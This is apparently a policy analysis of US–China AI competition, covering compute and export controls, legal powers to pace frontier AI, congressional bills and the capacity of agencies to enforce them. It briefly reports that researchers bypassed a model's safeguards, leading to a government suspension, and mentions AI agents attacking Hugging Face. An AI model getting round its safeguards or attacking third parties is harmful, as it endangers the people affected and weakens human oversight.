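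The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reaches a similar figure using deliberately generous assumptions about Huawei's output. Even if Huawei made twice as many chips in 2025 as the highest public estimate and kept doubling its output, its computing power would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027, because Nvidia is growing faster.

SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* gives a more optimistic estimate for China, in which the chipmaker SMIC could make tens of millions of Huawei processors a year if it devoted all its advanced production lines to them. The estimates are compatible, because a finished AI chip also needs enough fast memory.

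Estimates of current Chinese production are probably more reliable than those of smuggling, since analysts can study factories, equipment and finished products. Forecasts for 2030 are much less reliable because they depend on how quickly China learns to make memory. Huawei has also already brought one training chip forward by three quarters, to early 2027.

### Copying, theft and open release

Distillation is harder to control than chip sales because a developer's models have to answer its customers' questions. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes Chinese developers using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. It asks Congress to make clear that this is illegal and calls for companies to share evidence of it with each other and the government. Companies can also keep their newest models off the market, but they lose the revenue. According to Parekh (2026),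 in *AI*, American developers moved against distillation in November, the same month Washington restricted computing rentals.

Nobody has published a good measurement of how much distillation helps. The Institute for Progress calls distillation a key reason why Chinese models are only about 6.5 months behind even though the US has roughly 16 times as much compute for training. That is an inference from the small gap, which efficient Chinese research could also help explain.

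Gan's model gives a rough estimate of how much longer a lead would last with less copying. In its main example, a leader that stops completely with a six-month lead stays ahead for 12 months. If companies and governments halved the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader, the lead would last about 16.5 months. That share includes every kind of learning from the leader, so limits on distillation alone would extend the lead by less.

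There seems to be no public estimate of how often model weights are stolen. A government can set security standards for developers, warn them about spies and help them screen staff. The repealed export control on weights would have done little to prevent theft, because it relied on people applying for licences. China's public models still trail American ones, but this is weak evidence that China does not have the latest American weights, because a state could use a stolen model secretly for research or military work.

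Stolen weights lose their value as newer models replace them, but a stolen training method can improve every later model. People who change jobs also take research secrets with them. To stop this, a government would have to restrict where researchers can work.

Open release is the easiest channel to measure, because anyone can see what a company has published. It currently does little to reduce the American lead in model quality, since the best open models are Chinese. A government has to act before a model is published to close this channel.

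The US has more to lose in the market for AI services. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) argues that American chips and cloud services help Chinese models spread. Chip controls don't prevent this, because the chips stay with permitted customers.

### Two scenarios for the compute gap

On December 2, 2026, the research firm Rhodium Group published two scenarios for US policy. Its *Recursive Self-Denial* divides the compute installed in the US by all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent.

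In the transactional scenario, Washington lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud providers. In the strict scenario, it enforces limits on renting, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. Each scenario has two versions for 2030, depending on how fast China expands its own chip production.

| US policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows fast |
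|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7-fold | 5-fold | 3-fold |
| Strict enforcement | 12-fold | 17-fold | 5-fold |

The gap in 2027 depends mainly on American policy. Strict enforcement doubles it from 6-fold to 12-fold, because Chinese factories cannot replace the lost chips that quickly. By 2030, the gap under strict enforcement is 17-fold if Chinese production is low and 5-fold if it is high. Under the transactional policy, the range is 5-fold to 3-fold.

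Policy and production matter about equally to how much compute Chinese companies have relative to the US in 2030, provided that total American compute is similar in both scenarios. With slow growth in production, Chinese companies have 20% as much compute as the US under the transactional policy and 6% under strict enforcement. With fast growth, they have 33% and 20%. Fast growth adds 13 or 14 percentage points under either policy, and moving from strict enforcement to the transactional policy adds about as much. Production appears to matter much more under strict enforcement, where fast growth more than triples the percentage, but this is partly because the percentage starts at only 6%.

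Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent mix of the two policies, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and the president's advisers disagree. It also thinks either policy requires ending smuggling and unregulated renting. A government can't easily sell access on its own terms if buyers can get the same chips elsewhere.

### Whether the controls defeat themselves

In April 2025 Anthropic wrote that the first nation to develop powerful AI would gain "a decisive strategic advantage", and that export controls would be most effective if the US acted immediately. A year later it estimated that closing the routes for smuggling chips, renting computing and distilling models could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It reasoned that the advantage compounds because better models help to build their successors.

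Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, is the best-known opponent of tighter controls. He and others argue that the controls push China to build its own chip industry, and that the US would have more influence if Chinese developers kept depending on American chips. Nvidia would also earn more, so Nvidia and Anthropic both have a commercial interest in the dispute.

The evidence that controls have kept China short of compute is strong. Feith notes that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly called limited access to advanced chips a major constraint. Epoch AI says smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, which buyers would be unlikely to pay if Chinese chips were as good. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that Chinese developers trained more than 90% of 130 language models from 2017 to 2024 on Western hardware.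 That figure shows how much they depended on Western hardware, but it doesn't measure the effect of the controls, since many of those models came before the strictest rules.

There is much less evidence that the controls have kept Chinese models far behind. After four years of controls, the gap is still about six months. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) rate the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in chips and cloud services but level with China in models. Supporters of controls blame smuggling and rented computing, and estimates of both are large enough to make that plausible. Because of these leaks, nobody has yet seen what well-enforced controls would do.

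Huang's side can point to real Chinese progress since 2022. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) reports that Chinese developers are running strong open models on Chinese chips and beginning to train some on them. It finds that American controls coincided with faster chip production in China, and says scarcity probably encouraged more efficient models. The Tom's Hardware article *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction as Nvidia struggles* describes Chinese suppliers, with Nvidia out of the market, as becoming competitive in inference but not in training.

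However, China wanted its own chip industry before the controls. Anthropic points out that Beijing had launched its main industrial programs years earlier. Beijing's limits on H20 and H200 imports also weaken Huang's argument, because the US cannot keep China dependent by offering chips that Beijing turns away. Huang could reply that Beijing learned from the earlier controls not to rely on American suppliers. That may well be true, but Beijing would still have that reason to avoid them if the US lifted the controls now.

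China's dependence on American chips gives the US influence only if the US can credibly threaten to cut off supplies, and every such threat gives China another reason to make its own chips. Sales would still bring American companies revenue and might give Chinese developers less reason to improve Huawei's software.

Rhodium Group's figures allow a rough test of the self-reliance objection. If strict enforcement guaranteed fast growth in Chinese production and the transactional policy guaranteed slow growth, the US would have a 5-fold lead in 2030 under either policy, and strict enforcement would still have given it the larger lead in 2027. Strict enforcement would leave the US worse off in compute by 2030 only if it pushed Chinese production beyond Rhodium Group's optimistic case. The objection is stronger for the years after 2030, when a mature Chinese industry could also supply other countries.

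The choice depends partly on when a lead will matter most. If AI companies are likely to automate their research by 2028, the gap in 2027 matters more than the state of Chinese factories in 2030. If automation comes later or changes less than Anthropic expects, China's long-run capacity deserves more weight. I find the case for strict enforcement stronger over the next two or three years, mainly because Chinese production is still small.

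Strict enforcement would also let American companies slow down for longer before losing their lead. Doubling the 2027 compute gap means halving China's compute, which by the square-root rule would slow Chinese research by about 29%. If American research then moved at half of China's previous speed, a six-month lead would last about 29 months instead of 12. The gain would be smaller if much of China's progress comes from distillation, which takes far less compute than original research.

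## Checking that the government has the legal power

A lead over China gives the US time only if the government can make American companies use it. Chip controls restrict what companies sell abroad, but slowing their research at home requires a different legal power. To check for it, an analyst writes the strategy out as orders that state who has to do what, and by when. For each order, the analyst looks for a statute that authorises it, checks that the statute covers AI models, and asks whether a court would suspend the order before it achieved its purpose.

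Five orders cover most of what the strategies need: demanding information from a developer, testing a model before release, blocking the release, capping the compute used for research, and taking over the company. Regulated private development needs the first three. Pacing and a halt also need the cap, and a national project needs the takeover unless companies join willingly.

### The order of June 2

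*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, placed duties on federal agencies but none on developers. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability and design a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to models. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners.

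The order sets no penalty for a developer that declines. It also states that nothing in this part authorises compulsory licensing or approval before release. The legal website Just Security pointed out that the president could lawfully have imposed such a system only by relying on an existing statute, which the order does not do, or by getting a new one from Congress.

### Eighteen days in June

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of the same model: Fable 5 for general use, and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, for selected cybersecurity partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive took the finding to the Treasury secretary. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. From then on,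 it needed a licence to let any foreign national, including those it employed, use either model anywhere in the world.

The letter did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. On June 26 Commerce allowed a list of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

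The two sides disagree about whether the danger justified any of this. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the bypass could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method exposed only minor flaws, and that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration attack. It still trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. Anthropic has an interest in playing down the danger, but the government has published too little for outsiders to judge its case. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern.

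### Whether using a model counts as an export

Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations that implement it allow the department to send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce regularly sends such letters about chips bound for China, but that the breadth of this one was unprecedented. The regulations also treat the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the US as an export to that person's home country.

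The legal argument depends on what exactly Commerce was controlling. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers three possibilities:

- **The weights.** These fit the law best because they are the technology itself. But they stay on Anthropic's servers, so the control would mainly affect foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to fix the problem.
- **Dangerous outputs.** Instructions for a cyberattack might count as controlled technology. A ban on all foreign use would then make sense only if Anthropic's filters could not stop such outputs.
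- **Any use of the model.** This is what the letter restricted, and it has the weakest legal basis, because export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet.

Rozenshtein calls the authority plausible, but the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical. A user sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the weights or the source code. Commerce itself explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as a release. The regulations also exempt object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By the same logic, the risk that someone will distill a model should not turn ordinary use into a release. The letter also cited a rule about military-intelligence users from a few countries, including China and Russia,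 but applied the restriction to foreigners of every nationality.

Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* finds the government's case persuasive. It argues that export controls have always covered intangible technology, and that officials who fear foreigners could unlock dangerous abilities should stop access first and settle the technical dispute later. That is a good reason for Commerce to have an emergency power, but it doesn't show that Congress granted one. In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many lawmakers thought existing law was inadequate.

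Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on June 23. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never decide the question. Lawsuits over export controls are harder to win than most challenges to federal agencies, because Congress exempted export control decisions from the usual rules of judicial review. A challenger generally has to show that the department exceeded its authority under the statute or violated the Constitution.

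### Other statutes and the Constitution

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives a president more direct power over American companies. The president can make a company put defense contracts ahead of other work, and can allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense. Officials can also use the Act to collect information about industry. President Biden used it in an October 2023 executive order that required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but a president could issue a similar one quickly.

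A president might try to use the Act to reserve data centers for defense or safety work, leaving less compute for frontier research. Nobody has tested this, and a power to prioritize certain work is an awkward basis for forbidding other work. The Act does not allow a takeover either, since its power to requisition property lapsed in 1953. Congress must also renew most of the Act periodically, so a long-term strategy that relied on it would depend on those votes.

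After declaring an emergency over a foreign threat, a president can use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to block dealings in which foreigners have an interest. The Treasury already uses it to bar some cloud services to Russia. But the Harvard Law Review notes that the Act exempts "informational materials", which might include a model and its answers. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the Act does not authorize tariffs, so the justices may read it narrowly in other cases. The Act would be a poor basis for limiting what an American company does in its own data center. It might work better against Chinese models, because a 2019 order under the Act already restricts technology from foreign adversaries.

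The Constitution is the main obstacle to a government takeover of an AI developer. After President Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that he needed authority from Congress. A president who seized an AI developer would face the same objection. Even if Congress authorized the seizure, the Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay the owners fair compensation, which would be an enormous sum for a frontier company.

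The First Amendment matters more for licensing. Courts very rarely let the government forbid publication in advance, and in 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but wants any licensing system to include First Amendment protections regardless. These might resemble the protections the Supreme Court required for film censorship, where censors had to decide quickly, prove their case and make sure a court could promptly review their decision.

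A cap on compute should be easier to defend because it limits the use of machines, regardless of what anyone wants to express. Limits on publishing research into more efficient training would be much harder to defend, although Barnett thinks a long period of restraint needs some research restrictions. In *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, Frazier (2026) sees a similar problem with regulating the contents of the documents that developers use to give models their values.

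The table below matches the five orders to existing federal powers. Some states already go further than the federal government in requiring information from developers. California, for example, makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that the US needs mandatory incident reporting and the ability to investigate serious incidents.

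| Order | Closest federal power | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Demand information | Defense Production Act surveys | A permanent duty to report incidents, and a power to investigate them |
| Test before release | The voluntary framework | Any penalty for refusing |
| Block a release | An export control letter | Clear authority over remote use, and any authority over use by Americans |
| Cap research compute | Perhaps allocation under the Defense Production Act | A statute that clearly authorises a cap |
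| Take over a developer | None | A new statute, and money for compensation |

### What officials can get without a statute

The government has got companies to do more than this table suggests. On June 26, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration cleared a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing without explicit authority from Congress. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that usually disagrees with the Center about regulation, called the Fable letter the preclearance that the June order had disclaimed. In December, the White House's task force on superintelligence gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside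 safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

This kind of power works fast. Within 18 days, Commerce had taken a frontier model off the market, and Anthropic had changed its safeguards. But it is blunt, because officials worried about one bypass ended up shutting out every user. Companies also struggle to plan around it. The administration finished its voluntary framework in August without publishing it, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that outsiders still did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Rasser wants Congress to create a review agency with emergency powers designed for the purpose.

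Pressure also works only on companies that have something to lose. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework leaves out open models and relies on developers' cooperation, so it does little about Chinese open models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that once weights are public, export controls can help only at certain chokepoints.

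The June letter's biggest gap for pacing is that it did not cover research. Anthropic's American employees could legally have kept using Mythos 5 to build its successor. The AI Futures Project may therefore be right that the government could get companies to slow down with little setup time, if it means that companies would give in to pressure. The reader who objected that no law lets the government order a slowdown has the better legal argument.

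An uncertain legal basis matters more the longer a policy has to last. Suppose that each month there is a 10% chance that a court suspends an order. The order has a 90% chance of surviving one month, but only a 28% chance (0.9¹²) of surviving a year. An improvised power might therefore be enough to close a security hole, but pacing AI development for a year needs a statute.

### Three bills before Congress

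By December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI, but none had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. The comparison below draws on Hashim and colleagues.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
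| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Control over release | Government can block dangerous models | Developers need approval before release | Commerce secretary can block models |
| Limits on the pace of research | No | No | Yes |

FRONTIER sets no binding federal safety standards, so it would add the least. MONITOR would give the current informal approval system a legal basis. That would suit regulated private development, but a developer could still use an unapproved model for its own research.

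SAFE AI is the only one of the three that would give the government most of what pacing requires. Evaluators would test models before companies used them internally as well as before release. The regulator could make companies limit how fast their models' abilities grow, or limit the inputs to development, presumably including compute. It could also require a set amount of human oversight, and so in effect ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

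The commerce secretary's power to issue emergency orders halting development or release would take effect almost immediately, replacing the most legally doubtful of today's powers with a clear one. Most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. FRONTIER and MONITOR would also face delays, because a new regulator has to write detailed rules before it can enforce them, which often takes federal agencies a year or more.

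All three also have to start again if they don't pass before the current Congress ends in early January. If the next Congress passed SAFE AI in June 2027, most of its measures would take effect in December 2028. SAFE AI is still a discussion draft, and Maloy is its only Republican backer. Republican support for FRONTIER has weakened. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) described the original July version, which had Republican sponsors and would have replaced differing state rules with uniform national standards. The revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, and Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original, has not formally joined it.

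None of the three bills would order a halt. A September proposal comes closer, with a permanent ban on superintelligence and a cabinet department to enforce it (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

A new statute could also leave the government with less power than it has now. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, wrote that the bill would arguably make blocking a dangerous release legally harder than it already is. An analyst should therefore compare a bill with both the gaps in existing statutes and what officials can already do, including through pressure.

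### What China and the European Union can already order

Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, describes this as a government veto over which AI products Chinese citizens can use. The rules do not cover research that stays inside a company. But the government could probably cap a developer's compute or take over its work without passing a new law, because Chinese courts are not independent of the Communist Party and officials can tell companies what to do, as they did when they discouraged purchases of Nvidia's chips.

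The European Union has clearer statutory powers over frontier models than the US government does. Its AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ training operations. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test such models itself, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw one from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. The Act does not let the Commission cap research compute or take over a developer, and an American or Chinese company willing to give up its European customers could keep training its next model at home.

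## Checking that agencies can carry the policy out

The European Commission can order a company to withdraw a dangerous model, but its staff first have to work out that the model is dangerous. An analyst can assess whether an agency is able to do such work by splitting implementation capacity into seven parts and looking for evidence on each, since budgets and headcounts alone reveal little.

| Part | Question to ask | Sign of failure |
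|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | Could the agency's own people repeat a developer's safety tests and notice a misleading result? | Officials need the developer to interpret its results for them |
| Budget | Does the money cover computing, security and competitive pay for several years? | The agency borrows staff or computing from companies it oversees |
| Access to information | Can staff examine models that a company uses only internally, and see how it divides its compute? | Officials learn of serious incidents from the press |
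| Secure facilities | Can the agency safely hold weights, trade secrets and classified tests? | Companies have good reason to withhold their most informative evidence |
| Enforcement officers | How many sites could officers inspect this month, and in which countries? | Officers rely on the seller to count the chips |
| Clear authority | Which official decides, and who can overrule the decision? | Departments blame each other, or one writes another's rules |
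| Speed of decision | How long did the last five decisions take, from first evidence to final order? | Deadlines pass, and companies may go ahead by default |

Extra capacity in one area rarely makes up for a shortage in another. For example, a hundred excellent engineers who can't access a company's internal models can test only the models its customers already use. Records of past cases are better evidence of what an agency can do than organisation charts, because they show where the work stopped.

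### How the agencies compare

The figures below date from 2025 and early 2026. They give only a rough idea of scale, because the agencies have different jobs and some budgets have probably changed since.

| Agency | Size | Main work on frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | Up to $10 million from Congress for fiscal 2026 | Tests models, mostly by agreement with developers |
| BIS (US) | About $235 million for fiscal 2026 | Licenses exports and investigates smuggling |
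| AI Security Institute (UK) | About £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff | Tests models and researches safety, with developers' cooperation |
| AI Office (EU) | More than 125 staff | Enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models |
| Cyberspace Administration and other ministries (China) | No comparable public figure for AI staff | Approve public AI services and register algorithms |

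BIS has by far the largest of these budgets, but it must cover export controls on everything from machine tools to aircraft parts. In 2025 it had one export control officer stationed abroad to cover Southeast Asia and Australia, the region many of the smuggled chips apparently passed through. The EU's AI Office has strong legal powers, but its staff also handle research funding, industrial policy and the rest of the AI Act, which leaves far fewer than 125 people to work on testing frontier models.

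Britain's institute has more technical staff than most regulators could hire, but it depends on companies to grant it access. China's system is harder to assess from outside. Provincial offices handle much of the registration, and companies test their own models against a national standard that requires a bank of at least 2,000 questions, mostly about forbidden content. Officials who run this system well may still have little practice judging whether a model could escape human control.

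### The Institute for Progress plan

In August 2026 IFP published 23 recommendations for preparing the US government for automated AI research. The most basic gap it found is that officials lack information. They would need to know how much better a company's internal models are than its public ones, which research tasks the company hands to AI, how often people review the results, and how the company divides its compute. Companies disclose very little of this, and almost no law requires them to. Even the California and New York safety laws would not have required OpenAI to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July.

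IFP also concluded that the government lacks institutions to follow the technology closely, advise political leaders and coordinate a response. The government and the companies have no agreed guidelines for a sudden jump in AI's abilities. Intelligence agencies separately collect information on Chinese AI, and IFP wants them to set up a joint organisation whose analysts can all see the raw material.

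The plan would give CAISI at least $84 million a year. IFP had earlier proposed the same budget, to cover a staff of 184 as well as computing and other costs. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, suggested $50 million to $100 million. Either proposal would put CAISI roughly level with its British counterpart. IFP calls its figure a minimum and thinks managing an actual response to automated research would take substantially more.

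IFP considers CAISI's independence more important than its size. It wants CAISI to have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official and to place its own staff inside frontier companies. CAISI would be the government's main source of AI expertise, while the National Security Agency would help companies with security and the Treasury would handle risks to the financial system. CAISI would also write guidelines in advance on which level of risk should trigger which response, and on how companies could then move researchers and compute to safer work.

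One of IFP's proposals creates a conflict of interest. CAISI would sign contracts with frontier companies to support safety work, for example by subsidising computing for their alignment teams. An agency that pays for a company's safety program has a reason to report that the program is going well. Congress could reduce the problem by having separate offices award the money and judge the results.

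IFP chose its measures by five criteria. Each should:

- target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research turns out to be less dangerous than feared
- avoid putting careful companies and countries at a disadvantage
- avoid creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse

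CAISI's budget of $84 million would easily pass the cost test, since it would be about a tenth of 1% of what Microsoft alone spent on data centers in 2025. If automated research stalled, the same staff could still test models for hacking and biological risks. IFP is more cautious about requiring disclosure. It wants laws to cover risk management, incident reports, whistleblowers and the documents that describe how models should behave, but would let companies decide whether to publish most of the technical information it says the government lacks.

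These criteria are a good way to choose preparations that people with different views of the danger can support. They also exclude measures that would be expensive now but essential if the danger is real. A government that adopted the whole plan would therefore understand automated research much better but might still be unable to slow it. It would at least have trained specialists before an emergency, when no amount of money would let an agency recruit and train a hundred of them in a month.

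### The Megaspeed investigation

The American investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, shows how enforcement can stall even after officers have done their work. Megaspeed bought Nvidia chips, installed them in Southeast Asian data centers, and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. That business was generally legal at the time, but US officials suspected that some of the chips themselves had gone to China.

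According to press reports collected in Grunewald (2026), *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited the company late in 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000 chips, but could not find the other 50,000. The missing chips outnumber the roughly 40,000 H200s that Grunewald estimates China has received under the new export licences.

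Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it did not say how many it had found there. Nvidia also told officials it had visited eight data center operators, two of which said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) listed no public charges as of December 1. The missing chips are therefore grounds to suspect smuggling, but they do not prove it.

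The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) gave the official chronology in a joint statement on November 16. Commerce noticed suspicious activity and opened an investigation in 2024. In May 2025, its investigators asked Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

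BIS did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, until November 23, 2026, 17 months after the visit and about two to three years after the investigation began. Outsiders could not tell that anyone was investigating. In October 2025, a letter published by Senator Cotton's office asked Commerce to start investigating Megaspeed, although Commerce had been doing so since the previous year.

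Part of the delay may have come from a dispute over who was allowed to talk to the investigators. Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*, relays a *New York Times* account based largely on unnamed officials. In August 2025 Nvidia's general counsel emailed the agents, saying that Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, had given permission to contact them about the case. The agents declined a meeting and forwarded the emails to Kessler. According to a Commerce official, he told them to keep following the rules strictly. Some officials still feared that the contact could taint the case, and the Justice Department asked Commerce to pause its work. The two departments don't mention the emails or the pause in their statement.

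A criminal investigation can justify delaying a blacklisting, since a public listing warns the suspect. That reason was weak here, because agents had already interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive and newspapers had reported the suspicions by October 2025. BIS also did not have to wait for a conviction, since it eventually listed Megaspeed because of a "significant risk" of diversion while the criminal case was still open.

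The voting rules don't explain the delay either, because on paper they make it easier to add a company to the Entity List than to remove one. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) says the committee that decides is made up of Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. According to the Federal Register (2024), the committee can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

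Politics explains more of the delay in blacklisting Megaspeed than staffing does. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed Commerce, saying that other departments had pushed for a listing but "Commerce had the pen". Trump defended Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, saying he was just being careful not to upset China. Faisal (2026), in *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal*, cites Reuters as saying that BIS had added nobody to the list since October 2025. A 13-month gap suggests a general reluctance to blacklist companies more than a shortage of staff on one case.

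Commerce acted only after a scandal over a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive put the case on front pages. Rhodium Group notes that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed even the bureau's November rule on rented computing. But when senior officials wanted to restrict Anthropic's Fable 5 in June, Commerce sent its letter three days after the model's release. Because the same department can take three days or 17 months, an analyst should ask who wants a decision as well as how many people can prepare it.

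The listing covers Megaspeed and six related companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Suppliers now need a licence to sell them anything covered by US export rules, and BIS will normally refuse it. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubts that the order can block AI chips made outside the US, because it leaves out a footnote that similar listings contain. BIS replies that existing rules already cover advanced chips made abroad. That reply does not necessarily apply to less advanced chips, which may be the gap that *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* (Shilov, 2026) refers to.

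Commerce and Justice defend their wider record by pointing to 17 people charged in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, and to an 18-fold increase in fines for export violations. These are real results, but they don't show what share of smuggling the government catches, and a few large cases can account for most of the fines. In November, Senator Pete Ricketts proposed requiring Commerce to decide on Megaspeed within 30 days, with restrictions in the meantime. A general rule like this would help with future cases, because delay would then hurt the suspect as well as the government.

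### How many inspectors a country would need

Resident inspectors, whom Barnett suggests for AI, would give a government its own view of what companies are doing. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two at every operating nuclear plant. They work there every day, and specialists from regional offices join them for particular inspections. A similar system for frontier AI might rest on these assumptions:

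1. The country has seven frontier developers, the number of leading American companies that IFP lists for CAISI to consult.
2. Each developer needs eight inspectors: two each for compute records, internal use of models, security, and incidents.
3. The government watches the 30 largest AI data centers, with two inspectors at each, as at a nuclear plant.
4. Each resident inspector needs one specialist or manager at headquarters.
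5. Leave, training and vacancies mean that the agency has to employ 1.25 people to keep one post filled.

The developers need 56 resident posts and the data centers need 60, for a total of 116. Headquarters posts double the total to 232, and filling them all takes 290 people. At the cost per person in IFP's proposal, those 290 people would cost about $132 million a year. The 184 people in IFP's proposal would not be enough, even if they did no other work.

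The staffing estimate depends most on the number of data centers and the hours of coverage. With 100 data centers instead of 30, the agency would need 640 people. With 30 data centers but both posts at each staffed around the clock, it would need about 530. If tamper-resistant meters let one inspector cover two data centers, it would need only about 178. Better monitoring technology could therefore save more than a hundred salaries, which is a practical reason to develop it even if no other country agrees to use it.

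AI inspectors would also have a harder job than nuclear ones. A reactor's design changes slowly, and instruments can measure its temperature and pressure. An inspector in a data center can see that the chips are busy, but not whether they are training a new model or running an existing one for customers. Inspectors at the developer would have to compare its records of computing jobs with power use and network traffic at the data center. If the records showed a model running for customers but the traffic looked like training, specialists could investigate.

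Funding inspectors would probably be much easier than recruiting them. Even 640 inspectors would cost about $292 million a year, which is small compared with the industry's spending. But frontier companies want to hire the same people and can pay far more. If the agency could hire and train ten qualified people a month, it would need 29 months to reach 290, assuming nobody left, so it would have to start hiring well before a crisis.

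### Who should do the checking

Companies and outside auditors could take over much of this work. They already have many of the specialists, can pay market salaries, and can change their tests as fast as the models change. Two of the three main bills in Congress rely on independent organisations to test models. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, call independent evaluators inside companies the most obvious way to check that developers are keeping to an agreed pace. They add that government agencies, or competitors investigating each other, could also help.

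The Megaspeed case partly supports this view. Nvidia stopped selling to the company 17 months before the government blacklisted it, and knew its own sales records better than any official could. But Nvidia was checking one of its own large customers, and it has publicly given two quite different counts of the chips it found. A government that could not count the chips itself had no good way to tell which count was right.

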